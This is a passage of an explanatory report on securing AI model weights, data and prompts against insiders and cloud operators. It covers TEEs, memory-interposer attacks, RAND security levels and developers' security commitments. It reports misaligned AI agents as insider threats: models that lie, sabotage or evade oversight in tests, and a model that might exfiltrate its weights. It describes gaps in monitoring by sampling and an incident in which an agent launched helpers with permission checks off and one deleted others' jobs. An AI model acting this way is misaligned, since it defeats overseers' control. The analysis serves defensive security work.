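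1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

That sounds excellent, but she also has to recognise it. If she recognises only one in 20 of the poisoned records she reads, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

Checking a small random sample of the dataset takes little work and is effective against blatant poison. Even reading the whole dataset might not help against poison that looks like an ordinary answer, such as Phantom Transfer, so it is more useful there to limit how much of the dataset any one person can change.

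### AI agents with staff access

Developers increasingly have AI agents write code, run experiments and prepare data. An agent needs many of the same permissions as the employee whose work it does. Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, since such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. But version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to such models. This omission is awkward because the draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating its AI research.

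Many of the general measures still help against an AI agent. An agent can't send 2 terabytes through a 1-megabit connection any faster than a person can, and the experiments it designs have to run outside the enclave in confined environments. The draft also considers whether a model could signal to the outside by varying its chips' electromagnetic emissions, and calls for racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

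In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as potential insiders. Insider risk requires authorised access and harmful actions, but official definitions generally don't require the harm to be deliberate. Models increasingly have such access, including on classified US military networks, and in tests they have lied, sabotaged tasks and tried to evade oversight. Yet most official rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI. The paper recommends trying to provoke bad behaviour in realistic tests, continuously monitoring models in use, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring fail.

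They acknowledge that misbehaviour in an artificial test doesn't mean a model will misbehave in real work, but their recommendations don't depend on it doing so, because a model can also leak a secret by mistake. Martin and Mercer (2025), writing from a personnel security perspective in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They suggest replacing "person" with "entity" to cover AI. An honest mistake might not count under that definition, so the broader one is more useful to a developer that wants to keep its weights from leaking.

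Models and people pose different risks, and the differences affect which controls work, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Two-person approval assumes that two people rarely make the same mistake at the same time. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly approves 1% of bad requests, both will wrongly approve the same request only 0.01% of the time. Two copies of one model share weights and blind spots, so an attacker who can fool one can probably fool the other, and their joint error rate may be close to 1%. A hidden backdoor would also affect both copies. A developer that lets agents approve requests should therefore require at least one human approver and count all copies of a model as one approver.

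Other differences favour the developer. It can put a model through 10,000 simulated temptations before deploying it, which it couldn't do with a job candidate. It can also record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, and withdraw the agent's access in seconds. Background checks and references are no use for a model, but a provenance record of its training is a rough equivalent.

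### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. If every program that touches the weights has to wait a day for review, an experiment that needs ten attempts takes two working weeks instead of an afternoon. According to the draft, most work can happen in the outer network, on smaller models or by sending requests to the protected one. That is reasonable for much of a company's work, but research on a large model's internals, including a good deal of safety research, needs the weights themselves.

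Bandwidth limits hinder training across several sites even more. Machines training a model together must regularly exchange updates. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes, as large as the weights themselves, and would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues say that distributed training might prove infeasible, and tentatively suggest carrying updates between buildings on encrypted drives once a day.

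Few companies will accept Security Level 5 (SL5) before they have to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* therefore describes the goal as giving developers the option to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which would require preparing the buildings, chips and procedures in advance. A developer that waits may recognise a model's importance only after training it, and a thief who copied the weights before the switch would still have them.

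Another objection is that private companies can't vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. The draft concedes that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in its proposed national programme. Better vetting would help, but government vetting has failed too. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, and Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, both had authorised access to highly classified material. The best argument for two-person rules and bandwidth limits is that they still work when vetting has missed someone.

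Employees also have good reasons to dislike close monitoring. Suppose a company watches 1,000 people, one of whom is a spy, with a system that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten innocent people and probably the spy. If managers treat a flag as proof, they will usually punish an innocent person. Foreign staff are at particular risk, since many researchers have family abroad and would have to report contacts that their colleagues don't have. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

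A developer can protect weights and data from its own staff partly by monitoring systems more than people. A log of who opened which we ​ight file gives the company most of the information it needs and is much less intrusive than reading employees' private messages. The draft reserves its most intensive monitoring for weight custodians and directs it at what they do on restricted systems. Keeping this group small spares most staff that level of monitoring.

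Tighter access may also leave fewer people able to notice wrongdoing. If 500 researchers can inspect a model's training data, an executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty has to hide it from all of them. If only five custodians can inspect it, she may just need to choose people who will cooperate. Strict confidentiality agreements and post-employment restrictions could also discourage the custodians from speaking up.

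This objection is serious, but it concerns staff's ability to inspect the model and its data, which doesn't require the ability to copy the weights. A developer can let hundreds of employees question the model, read the training records and run approved tests while letting almost nobody export the weights. The enclave design permits this because it lets requests in and short answers out. Anyone who can read the fine-tuning data can still photograph or retype it, so the developer has to weigh the risk of leaks against the benefit of having more people check the data. The developer also needs a protected way for staff to report concerns to someone the executives don't control.

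Protecting weights and data from insiders is harder when AI agents replace employees. Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing by a model as an insider risk, and a company has obvious reasons to stop its software from sending confidential documents to journalists. But if agents do most of the work and are trained never to report anything outside the company, the few remaining people have to notice wrongdoing that a larger staff might have seen. A developer could let its agents report concerns to an independent auditor, with every report logged. This would keep secrets inside while giving someone other than the executives a chance to hear about the problem.

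## How can weights, data and prompts be protected from the cloud operator?

The cloud operator hires the people who administer the bank's rented machines, so the bank can't vet or watch them the way a developer can its own custodians. By default, these administrators can access nearly everything the bank runs on those machines.

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates these machines and assigns each one its memory. An administrator can use it to copy a running machine's memory without leaving any trace inside the machine. For the bank's assistant, the copy could include the weights, the adapter, the system prompt and whatever customers are asking at that moment. Asad and Grunseid (2026) add in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that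 the host operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, or someone with physical access could read the same data.

Encrypting the disks and the network doesn't prevent a cloud administrator from copying the weights and the questions from memory, because the machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. The disk key is in memory too, so an administrator who copies the memory can probably decrypt the disk as well.

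Confidential computing tries to close this gap by running the sensitive work in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system can't read its memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and its hardware can produce signed proof of which program it is running. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main versions for servers, protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting everything it writes to memory. NVIDIA's recent AI chips also have a confidential computing mode.

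### From start-up to encrypted reply

Before deployment, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then locks the data key with a second key, which stays in a key management service, a system that uses keys on request without handing them out. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage. On hardware like NVIDIA's, the rest goes roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, including the firmware, the operating system and the program that loads the model. It adds each hash to a running value,

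   *m ← H(m ‖ H(component))*,

   where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing one byte of any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final *m*, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The loading program creates a fresh pair of keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the new public key. This is remote attestation, and the signature traces back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The accelerator (the AI chip) produces a report of its own.
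3. The key management service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If both are right, it unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it back. The operator's network carries the message, but only the program in the TEE can open it.
4. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
5. The processor and the accelerator agree on a session key. The processor encrypts the weights again and sends them across, and the accelerator decrypts them in memory that the host can't read.
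6. The bank's software checks an attestation report for itself, then encrypts the system prompt and the customer's question so that only the TEE can read them.
7. The model writes its answer, and the TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Some systems skip step 6 and use ordinary web encryption that ends at the operator's front-end server. The operator can then read every question and answer, but not the weights. Other systems connect an ordinary accelerator to a processor's TEE without encrypting the path between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is not fully secure.

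The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. A loader has to decrypt the weights, and one with a hidden function that sends them elsewhere would attest just as well as one without it. The developer, the bank and the operator therefore all need to inspect the loader's source code. They also need to confirm that the running program came from that source, which they can do if each of them can build the source and get an identical file.

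### Who controls the decryption key

The arrangement depends on step 3, so it matters who runs the key management service. The cloud operator's own service is the most convenient choice but the weakest. The operator has physical and network access to it, and anyone who takes over the customer's administrator account can edit the release policy and grant themselves the key.

The developer can run the service on its own machine instead. This removes the operator from the decision, but the developer has to build a secure service and check attestation reports correctly, which is harder than it sounds. In a third arrangement, the service runs inside the TEE and the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, although some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

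The list of approved measurements also needs upkeep. If an old loader has a known flaw but its measurement is still on the list, an attacker who controls the host can start that loader, let it collect the key legitimately, and then exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, the developer can keep the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### Four deployments compared

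The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic can hide the weights from everyone but their owner, and the prompts from everyone but the user. Companies have built systems that provide different parts of this protection.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a reference architecture for a business that runs somebody else's secret model. The model provider sets the conditions for releasing the key, the business decides what data to put in and what to log, and the machine's operator is trusted only to keep the service running. Prompts pass through the business's own application first, so its developers can see them, and NVIDIA says its design doesn't prevent that application from logging them.

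Cohere, a model developer, sells a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that focuses on protecting prompts and responses. The customer's software encrypts each request with keys that the TEE generated. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the request. The operator can still see when requests arrive and how large they are.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple designs the chips and runs the servers, so there is no separate cloud operator, and the system is meant to keep Apple's own staff from reading what users send. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) compares such systems and credits Private Cloud Compute with secure start-up and remote attestation, but puts question marks against several details of its design.

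| Arrangement | Who can see the weights | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who could still break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rented machine | Their owner and the cloud operator | The user, the business and the cloud operator | Any of the operator's administrators |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's full design | Their owner | The user | Whoever controls the key service or builds the loader |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | The model provider | The business, its application developers and anyone who reads its logs | The administrators of key release; a model provider that supplies a malicious program |
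| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | The model's supplier (Cohere's guarantee covers only prompts and responses) | The customer | The makers of the chips and their firmware |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | The user | Apple, as maker of the chips |

All but the first row assume that the TEE itself holds.

### Adding the weights and prompt to the measurement

A loader written for any model has the same measurement whichever model it loads, so the bank can't tell from the attestation report in step 2 whether it is using the weights it tested. The bank's own start-up check against the test record isn't enough on an ordinary rented machine, because the operator could alter the checking software to always report a match.

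*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a research system built on AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 that does the hashing inside the TEE. Omega first attests the platform, which includes the processor, the accelerator and Omega's own software. The first time someone uses an application, Omega hashes the model, the LoRA adapter, the agent's code and its policy. After each task, it adds hashes of the input and the result, along with a random number from the user that stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. It reuses the platform's measurements because booting a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds.

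The bank could compare such a report with its test record. If the operator swapped the adapter or added a line to the system prompt, one hash would differ and the bank's software could refuse the answer. To detect prompt changes, the bank would have to store the prompt where Omega measures it, for example with the agent's code. Omega assumes that a component with the right hash behaves well, so an adapter trained on poisoned data would still pass.

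### Fine-tuning on private data

When the bank fine-tunes a model in the cloud, the developer may refuse to show the bank its base weights, and the bank may refuse to show the developer its customers' conversations. Each encrypts its own files and releases its key only to a training program that both have inspected. The program decrypts the files inside the TEE, trains the adapter, and encrypts the adapter before it leaves the TEE.

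Training can leak data in more ways than answering questions can. It saves checkpoints, and its error logs may contain the record that caused a crash. The program has to encrypt both the checkpoints and the logs so that only an approved copy of itself can open them after a restart. A dishonest training program could also hide conversations in the adapter's numbers, and a 100-megabyte adapter has room for all 50,000 of them. The bank should therefore hold the only key to the finished adapter.

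The TEE can sign the training record, with a dataset hash it computes from the data it trains on. As long as the hardware isn't compromised, nobody can train on other data and report the approved dataset's hash.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead by running each workload with it on and again with it off, on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. They work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report unfavorable results.

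| Workload | Accelerators | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 8 | About 3% |
| The same | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same, but only 256 tokens out | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B on unmodified serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, on modified software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 1 | Too small to measure |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
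| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

(Single runs varied by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid repeated the first two measurements five times or more.)

The calculations inside the accelerator hardly slow down at all, and nearly all the cost comes from communication. Each time the processor hands the accelerator a job, encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds. When vLLM, a popular serving program, ran a model with 9 billion weights, it handed over about 185 jobs for each round of tokens, which adds

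185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

to a round that otherwise takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this by bundling the jobs together. Unmodified software can also lose time because the protection forces it to wait for each token to come back before it starts on the next, and this caused the 34 to 39% slowdown in the table.

Encrypting traffic between accelerators takes up 10 to 18% of their bandwidth, and software can't remove this overhead. It mostly slows the reading of the prompt, so it matters most when prompts are long and answers are short, which is fairly typical of a bank's assistant. If the bank can compress its model enough to fit on one accelerator, it avoids this problem, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B suggests that almost no overhead would remain.

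Loading is slower too. Data moved from the processor to the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6, so 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The bank would face this delay only when it starts the model.

Confidential computing now works across eight accelerators in one server but is much less convenient across several servers. Accelerators in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network. NVIDIA's chips block these direct transfers when the protection is on, so the data has to pass through both machines' processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this indirect route, so their 13% figure shouldn't be applied to training a frontier model, which takes thousands of accelerators. A new standard called TDISP should allow direct transfers between protected devices once chips and drivers support it.

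### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks in 2025 showed that someone who can open the server can defeat these TEEs cheaply. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. An observer can't read this text directly, but can tell when a value comes back. If there are only a few possible values, the observer can work out which encrypted text stands for which value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers didn't have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some protection to raise that limit to a terabyte.

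| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An interposer that reads older DDR4 memory | Secrets protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | An interposer on DDR4 memory that makes two addresses lead to the same place | Data protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope, though Intel says that an integrity mode on newer processors can help |
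| TEE.fail | An interposer on current DDR5 memory, plus control of the host's operating system | Intel's attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Out of scope; no fix planned |

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

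The theft of attestation keys is the worst result because it undermines every later step. An attacker with such a key can run an ordinary program on an unprotected machine, write the approved measurement into a report and sign it. The key management service then accepts the report and sends the attacker the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues forged reports that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running an unprotected workload, by presenting a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer.

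Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel has also said that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, and AMD plans no update either.

#### When the adversary owns the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre. Intel advises that customers "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, which controls the building's doors, cameras and staff.

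How much this matters depends on who the bank is worried about. A TEE is a strong defence against a criminal who breaks into the operator's systems from abroad or a dishonest support engineer who works from home, because neither can physically tamper with the server. A technician in the data centre would need to open the right server unobserved and also control its operating system, and a well-run operator gives those two kinds of access to different people. The TEE offers much less protection if the adversary is the operator itself, or a government that can give it orders, because the company can schedule the maintenance visit and switch off the cameras.

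An attacker can also extract an attestation key from a machine they own, such as a used server. Customers can guard against this by accepting reports only from specific processors that they know to be in guarded data centres, and some companies have begun to do so. This doesn't protect against the cloud operator, whose own machines are on the approved list.

Sellers have sometimes overstated the hardware's security. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the 2025 attacks contradict. Cohere is more careful and lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as invasive chip probing, as a remaining risk. But using an interposer plugged in under a memory module requires much less skill than chip probing.

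#### Side channels and software flaws

Some side-channel attacks need no physical access. A side channel is an indirect clue to a secret, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of the processor's cache it uses. A cloud operator is well placed to collect such clues because its hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs. In 2024, researchers used the HyperTheft attack to recover model weights from patterns in a TEE's encrypted memory. NVIDIA's architecture doesn't protect against side channels, and the designs of Omega and Ascend-CC don't cover them either.

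Researchers also find flaws that updates can fix. CacheWarp, published in 2023, let a malicious hypervisor tamper with programs inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD processors used a weak method to check the signatures on their internal code, so somebody with administrator access could load a malicious version. AMD issued updates for both, but they protect the bank only if the operator installs them. An attestation report includes the processor's firmware version, so the key management service can refuse machines that are out of date, but it has no similar way to refuse a machine that contains an interposer.

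### Accelerators that don't trust the host

TEE.fail worked against NVIDIA's protection because the accelerator, despite having its own security features, still relied on the processor next to it. The SL5 draft standard calls for accelerators without that dependence. The accelerator must control which parts of its memory the host can access, and the host must be unable to override those restrictions. The accelerator must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection for the parts of the chip that hold unencrypted data.

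Ascend-CC is their main example of how this could work. Dhar and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, built it by changing the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator. The model's owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the accelerator, and the host only ever handles encrypted files:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the accelerator's memory, then tells it to start.
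2. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory. If this fails for any reason, it stops.
3. It checks that the list of operations is the one the model's owner approved, in the same order. Without this check, a hostile host could insert an extra operation that copied some of the weights into the output.
4. It decrypts the model and data, and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the result with the user's key, and only then lets the host collect it.

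An attacker would gain little here from an interposer on the host's memory, because that memory contains no unencrypted secrets or attestation keys. The trusted computing base also shrinks, because it no longer includes the host's processor or the operating system in a confidential virtual machine.

The slowdown was under 0.1% for most Llama models, though it reached 16% for a tiny model with very short inputs. The largest model had 13 billion weights and fitted on one accelerator, so the experiments give little evidence about the far larger models that SL5 is meant for. Dhar and colleagues give only an informal argument for the design's security.

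| SL5 requirement | NVIDIA Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator proves its identity and firmware | Yes | Yes |
| The accelerator itself shuts out the host | Relies on a TEE in the host's processor | Yes |
| It runs only approved code, in harmless combinations | Relies on the host's TEE for the code; doesn't check combinations | Checks each operation and the order |
| It encrypts traffic to other accelerators | Yes | Not tested |
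| It resists physical tampering | NVIDIA excludes physical attacks | The design assumes that the chip is safe |

Developers can't add these features to chips they already own. Thiergart and colleagues say developers should be negotiating with chip makers now because hardware security takes years to develop. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will exist by their target of 2028 or 2029. In the meantime, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of the merged operations leaks data, alone or in combination. This requires no new hardware but makes the software more complicated.

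### Depending on the chip makers

Confidential computing removes the operator's administrators from the trusted computing base and puts the chip makers in it. Cohere's list of what its customers must trust includes the processor and its firmware, NVIDIA's accelerator and its firmware, and an Intel service that checks attestation reports. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can't inspect it, although attestation can prove that it is genuine.

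This is usually a good trade. A chip maker has no day-to-day access to the bank's machines, and it would lose a lot of business if caught planting a back door. But the theft of a manufacturer's signing key, or a flaw in a widely used processor, affects every customer at once, whereas a dishonest administrator can harm only one operator's customers.

A government might also pressure a chip maker in its own country. An American developer would probably hesitate to rely on a root key that Huawei burned into a chip, and a Chinese bank could have the same worry about Intel and NVIDIA. Dhar and colleagues think their approach would work on other companies' accelerators, which would at least let customers choose whom to trust.

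### Encrypted computation and private hardware

In principle, an operator could run a model without ever decrypting the customer's data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In one well-known scheme, if *E(x)* is the encrypted form of *x*, then

*E(x₁)^w₁ · E(x₂)^w₂ = E(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)*.

The operator works only with the encrypted values on the left, and the customer decrypts the answer. Weighted sums like this make up most of the computation in a neural network. But a network also needs steps that aren't sums. This scheme can't do them, and the schemes that can are far slower. In this version, the operator has to know the weights *w₁* and *w₂*, so the scheme protects the bank's customers but not the developer's model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider homomorphic encryption too immature for AI models at the scale and speed people need.

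Another method splits the data between two operators. The bank picks random numbers *r*, sends *r* to one operator and *x − r* to the other, and adds up what they return:

*Wr + W(x − r) = Wx*.

Neither operator learns anything about *x* unless the two combine their data. The steps that aren't sums are again the difficult ones, because the operators have to exchange messages at each one. Dhar and colleagues judge both methods impractical for large models.

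The bank could also buy its own servers. It would then have no cloud operator to worry about and could decide who enters the server room. It would still need to trust its own administrators and technicians, and most banks have less experience than a large cloud company in running AI hardware securely. A TEE would still be useful because it protects against administrators who work remotely. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, which is much easier to accept if the bank guards the room well.

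The developer may like this arrangement less. If it licenses a secret model to run on the bank's own servers, the bank has physical access to the hardware, so the developer has to rely on the TEE to keep the weights from the bank.

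## How well do developers protect these assets today, and what does the law require?

Anthropic doesn't claim that it can protect its model weights from a sophisticated insider, or from state hackers who can combine software flaws that nobody else knows about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, adds that Anthropic thinks no other frontier developer can stop these attackers either. Outsiders mostly have to take developers' word for how well they protect against weaker attackers. The main laws so far require developers to describe their security and follow that description, but don't set a minimum level of security.

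### RAND's five security levels

People usually discuss weight security using the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers by their resources and defines a security level for each kind. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from intelligence agencies, security companies and AI developers.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's rough resources | Some of what the defender adds |
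|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as a second login step |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; tests by outside security firms |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Far fewer people with access; two independent layers of defence |
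| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Output limits built into hardware; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving users; eight layers |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are routine, such as guessing passwords or attacking unpatched software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, listening to a machine's electromagnetic emissions and seizing the building by force. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for the first three kinds of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them. Extra work on one route doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a developer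 with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds than those estimates.

The levels are approximate. RAND said its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own judgment. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

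RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In his later proposal for a national programme, Nevo wrote that if US security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

### Why know-how is harder to lock up than a file

A rival who can't steal a model might steal the knowledge of how to build one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to this kind of knowledge in July 2026. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. This is a factor of

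2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

per year, so somebody who learned two years of a developer's secrets could in principle train a similar model for about an eighth of the computing cost.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across source code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A researcher can explain a better training method in conversation, whereas a terabyte of weights is too large for anyone to memorise.

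Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to know-how, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing details out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former employees. Their experts judged some vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

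Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second level, sensitive research is shared only with the teams that need it. At the fifth, nobody may work on more than one of the most secret projects or work remotely on protected methods, and researchers face travel restrictions and might live on site. That would be very disruptive, since much AI research combines ideas from different projects. The experts also disagreed about soundproofed and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

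### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as an industry-wide recommendation, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate large amounts of research. For the weapons risk, Anthropic itself plans to maintain protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

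This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier policy. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It still makes a conditional version of that commitment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained.

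Anthropic publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as subject to change. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By July 2027 it wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect both its weights and its training process. But it also thinks its systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models that most need protection could arrive before the July improvements are finished.

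The roadmap also shows how far Anthropic is from the isolation that SL5 requires. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, without matching physical security, to find out how much they would slow work down. It also planned to run some models in isolation soon. A second project is further along. A prototype on Anthropic's live service checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all its internal token traffic. So far the signatures have caught one rare and harmless glitch.

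Nevo criticised two other developers for promising too little. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a level that isn't meant to stop criminal groups or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was discussing version 2 of each company's framework, so these criticisms may not apply to later versions.

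### What developers report about themselves

The August risk report describes Anthropic's security more specifically than the company's commitments do. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current weight security to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This falls short of a full SL3 on RAND's scale, which also covers insiders with significant access. The gap could be wide, because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, and people have disagreed publicly about whether these include staff at its cloud providers.

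The report lists ten controls on weights. Besides the bandwidth limits and two-person approval that Anthropic announced in 2025, they include physical security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten. It has good reasons not to publish its weaknesses, but readers can't tell which four controls work without a caveat.

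Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it uses computing from a growing number of providers, some with weaker security than others. It also points out that measures against distillation and misuse make stealing the weights more attractive, because they block easier ways to access a model's capabilities.

Monitoring of AI agents inside the company is uneven too. Anthropic checks all of one category of agent traffic but only 0.2% of another. If an agent's misbehaviour showed up in ten separate exchanges in the second category, and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance of its seeing any of them would be

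1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

In one incident, an agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One helper deleted many of other people's jobs, apparently by mistake. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and the company found out only because the jobs disappeared.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, and a developer that reports fewer problems isn't necessarily more secure. But the report also shows why self-assessment isn't enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate and test models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught. Anthropic hadn't considered these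 platforms in its February risk report, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap also matters for fine-tuning data. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors that employ these contractors, and an attacker who could do this to misuse a model could perhaps also have done it to poison one.

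### Outside audits

Outside reviewers of parts of Anthropic's work have been more critical than the company itself. A researcher from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR also read non-public material behind Anthropic's February report and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

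Neither exercise was an audit of weight security. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and contains redactions that stop outsiders from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but hadn't done so by August. The policy also promises a roughly annual third-party check of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but a company can follow every procedure and still have poor security.

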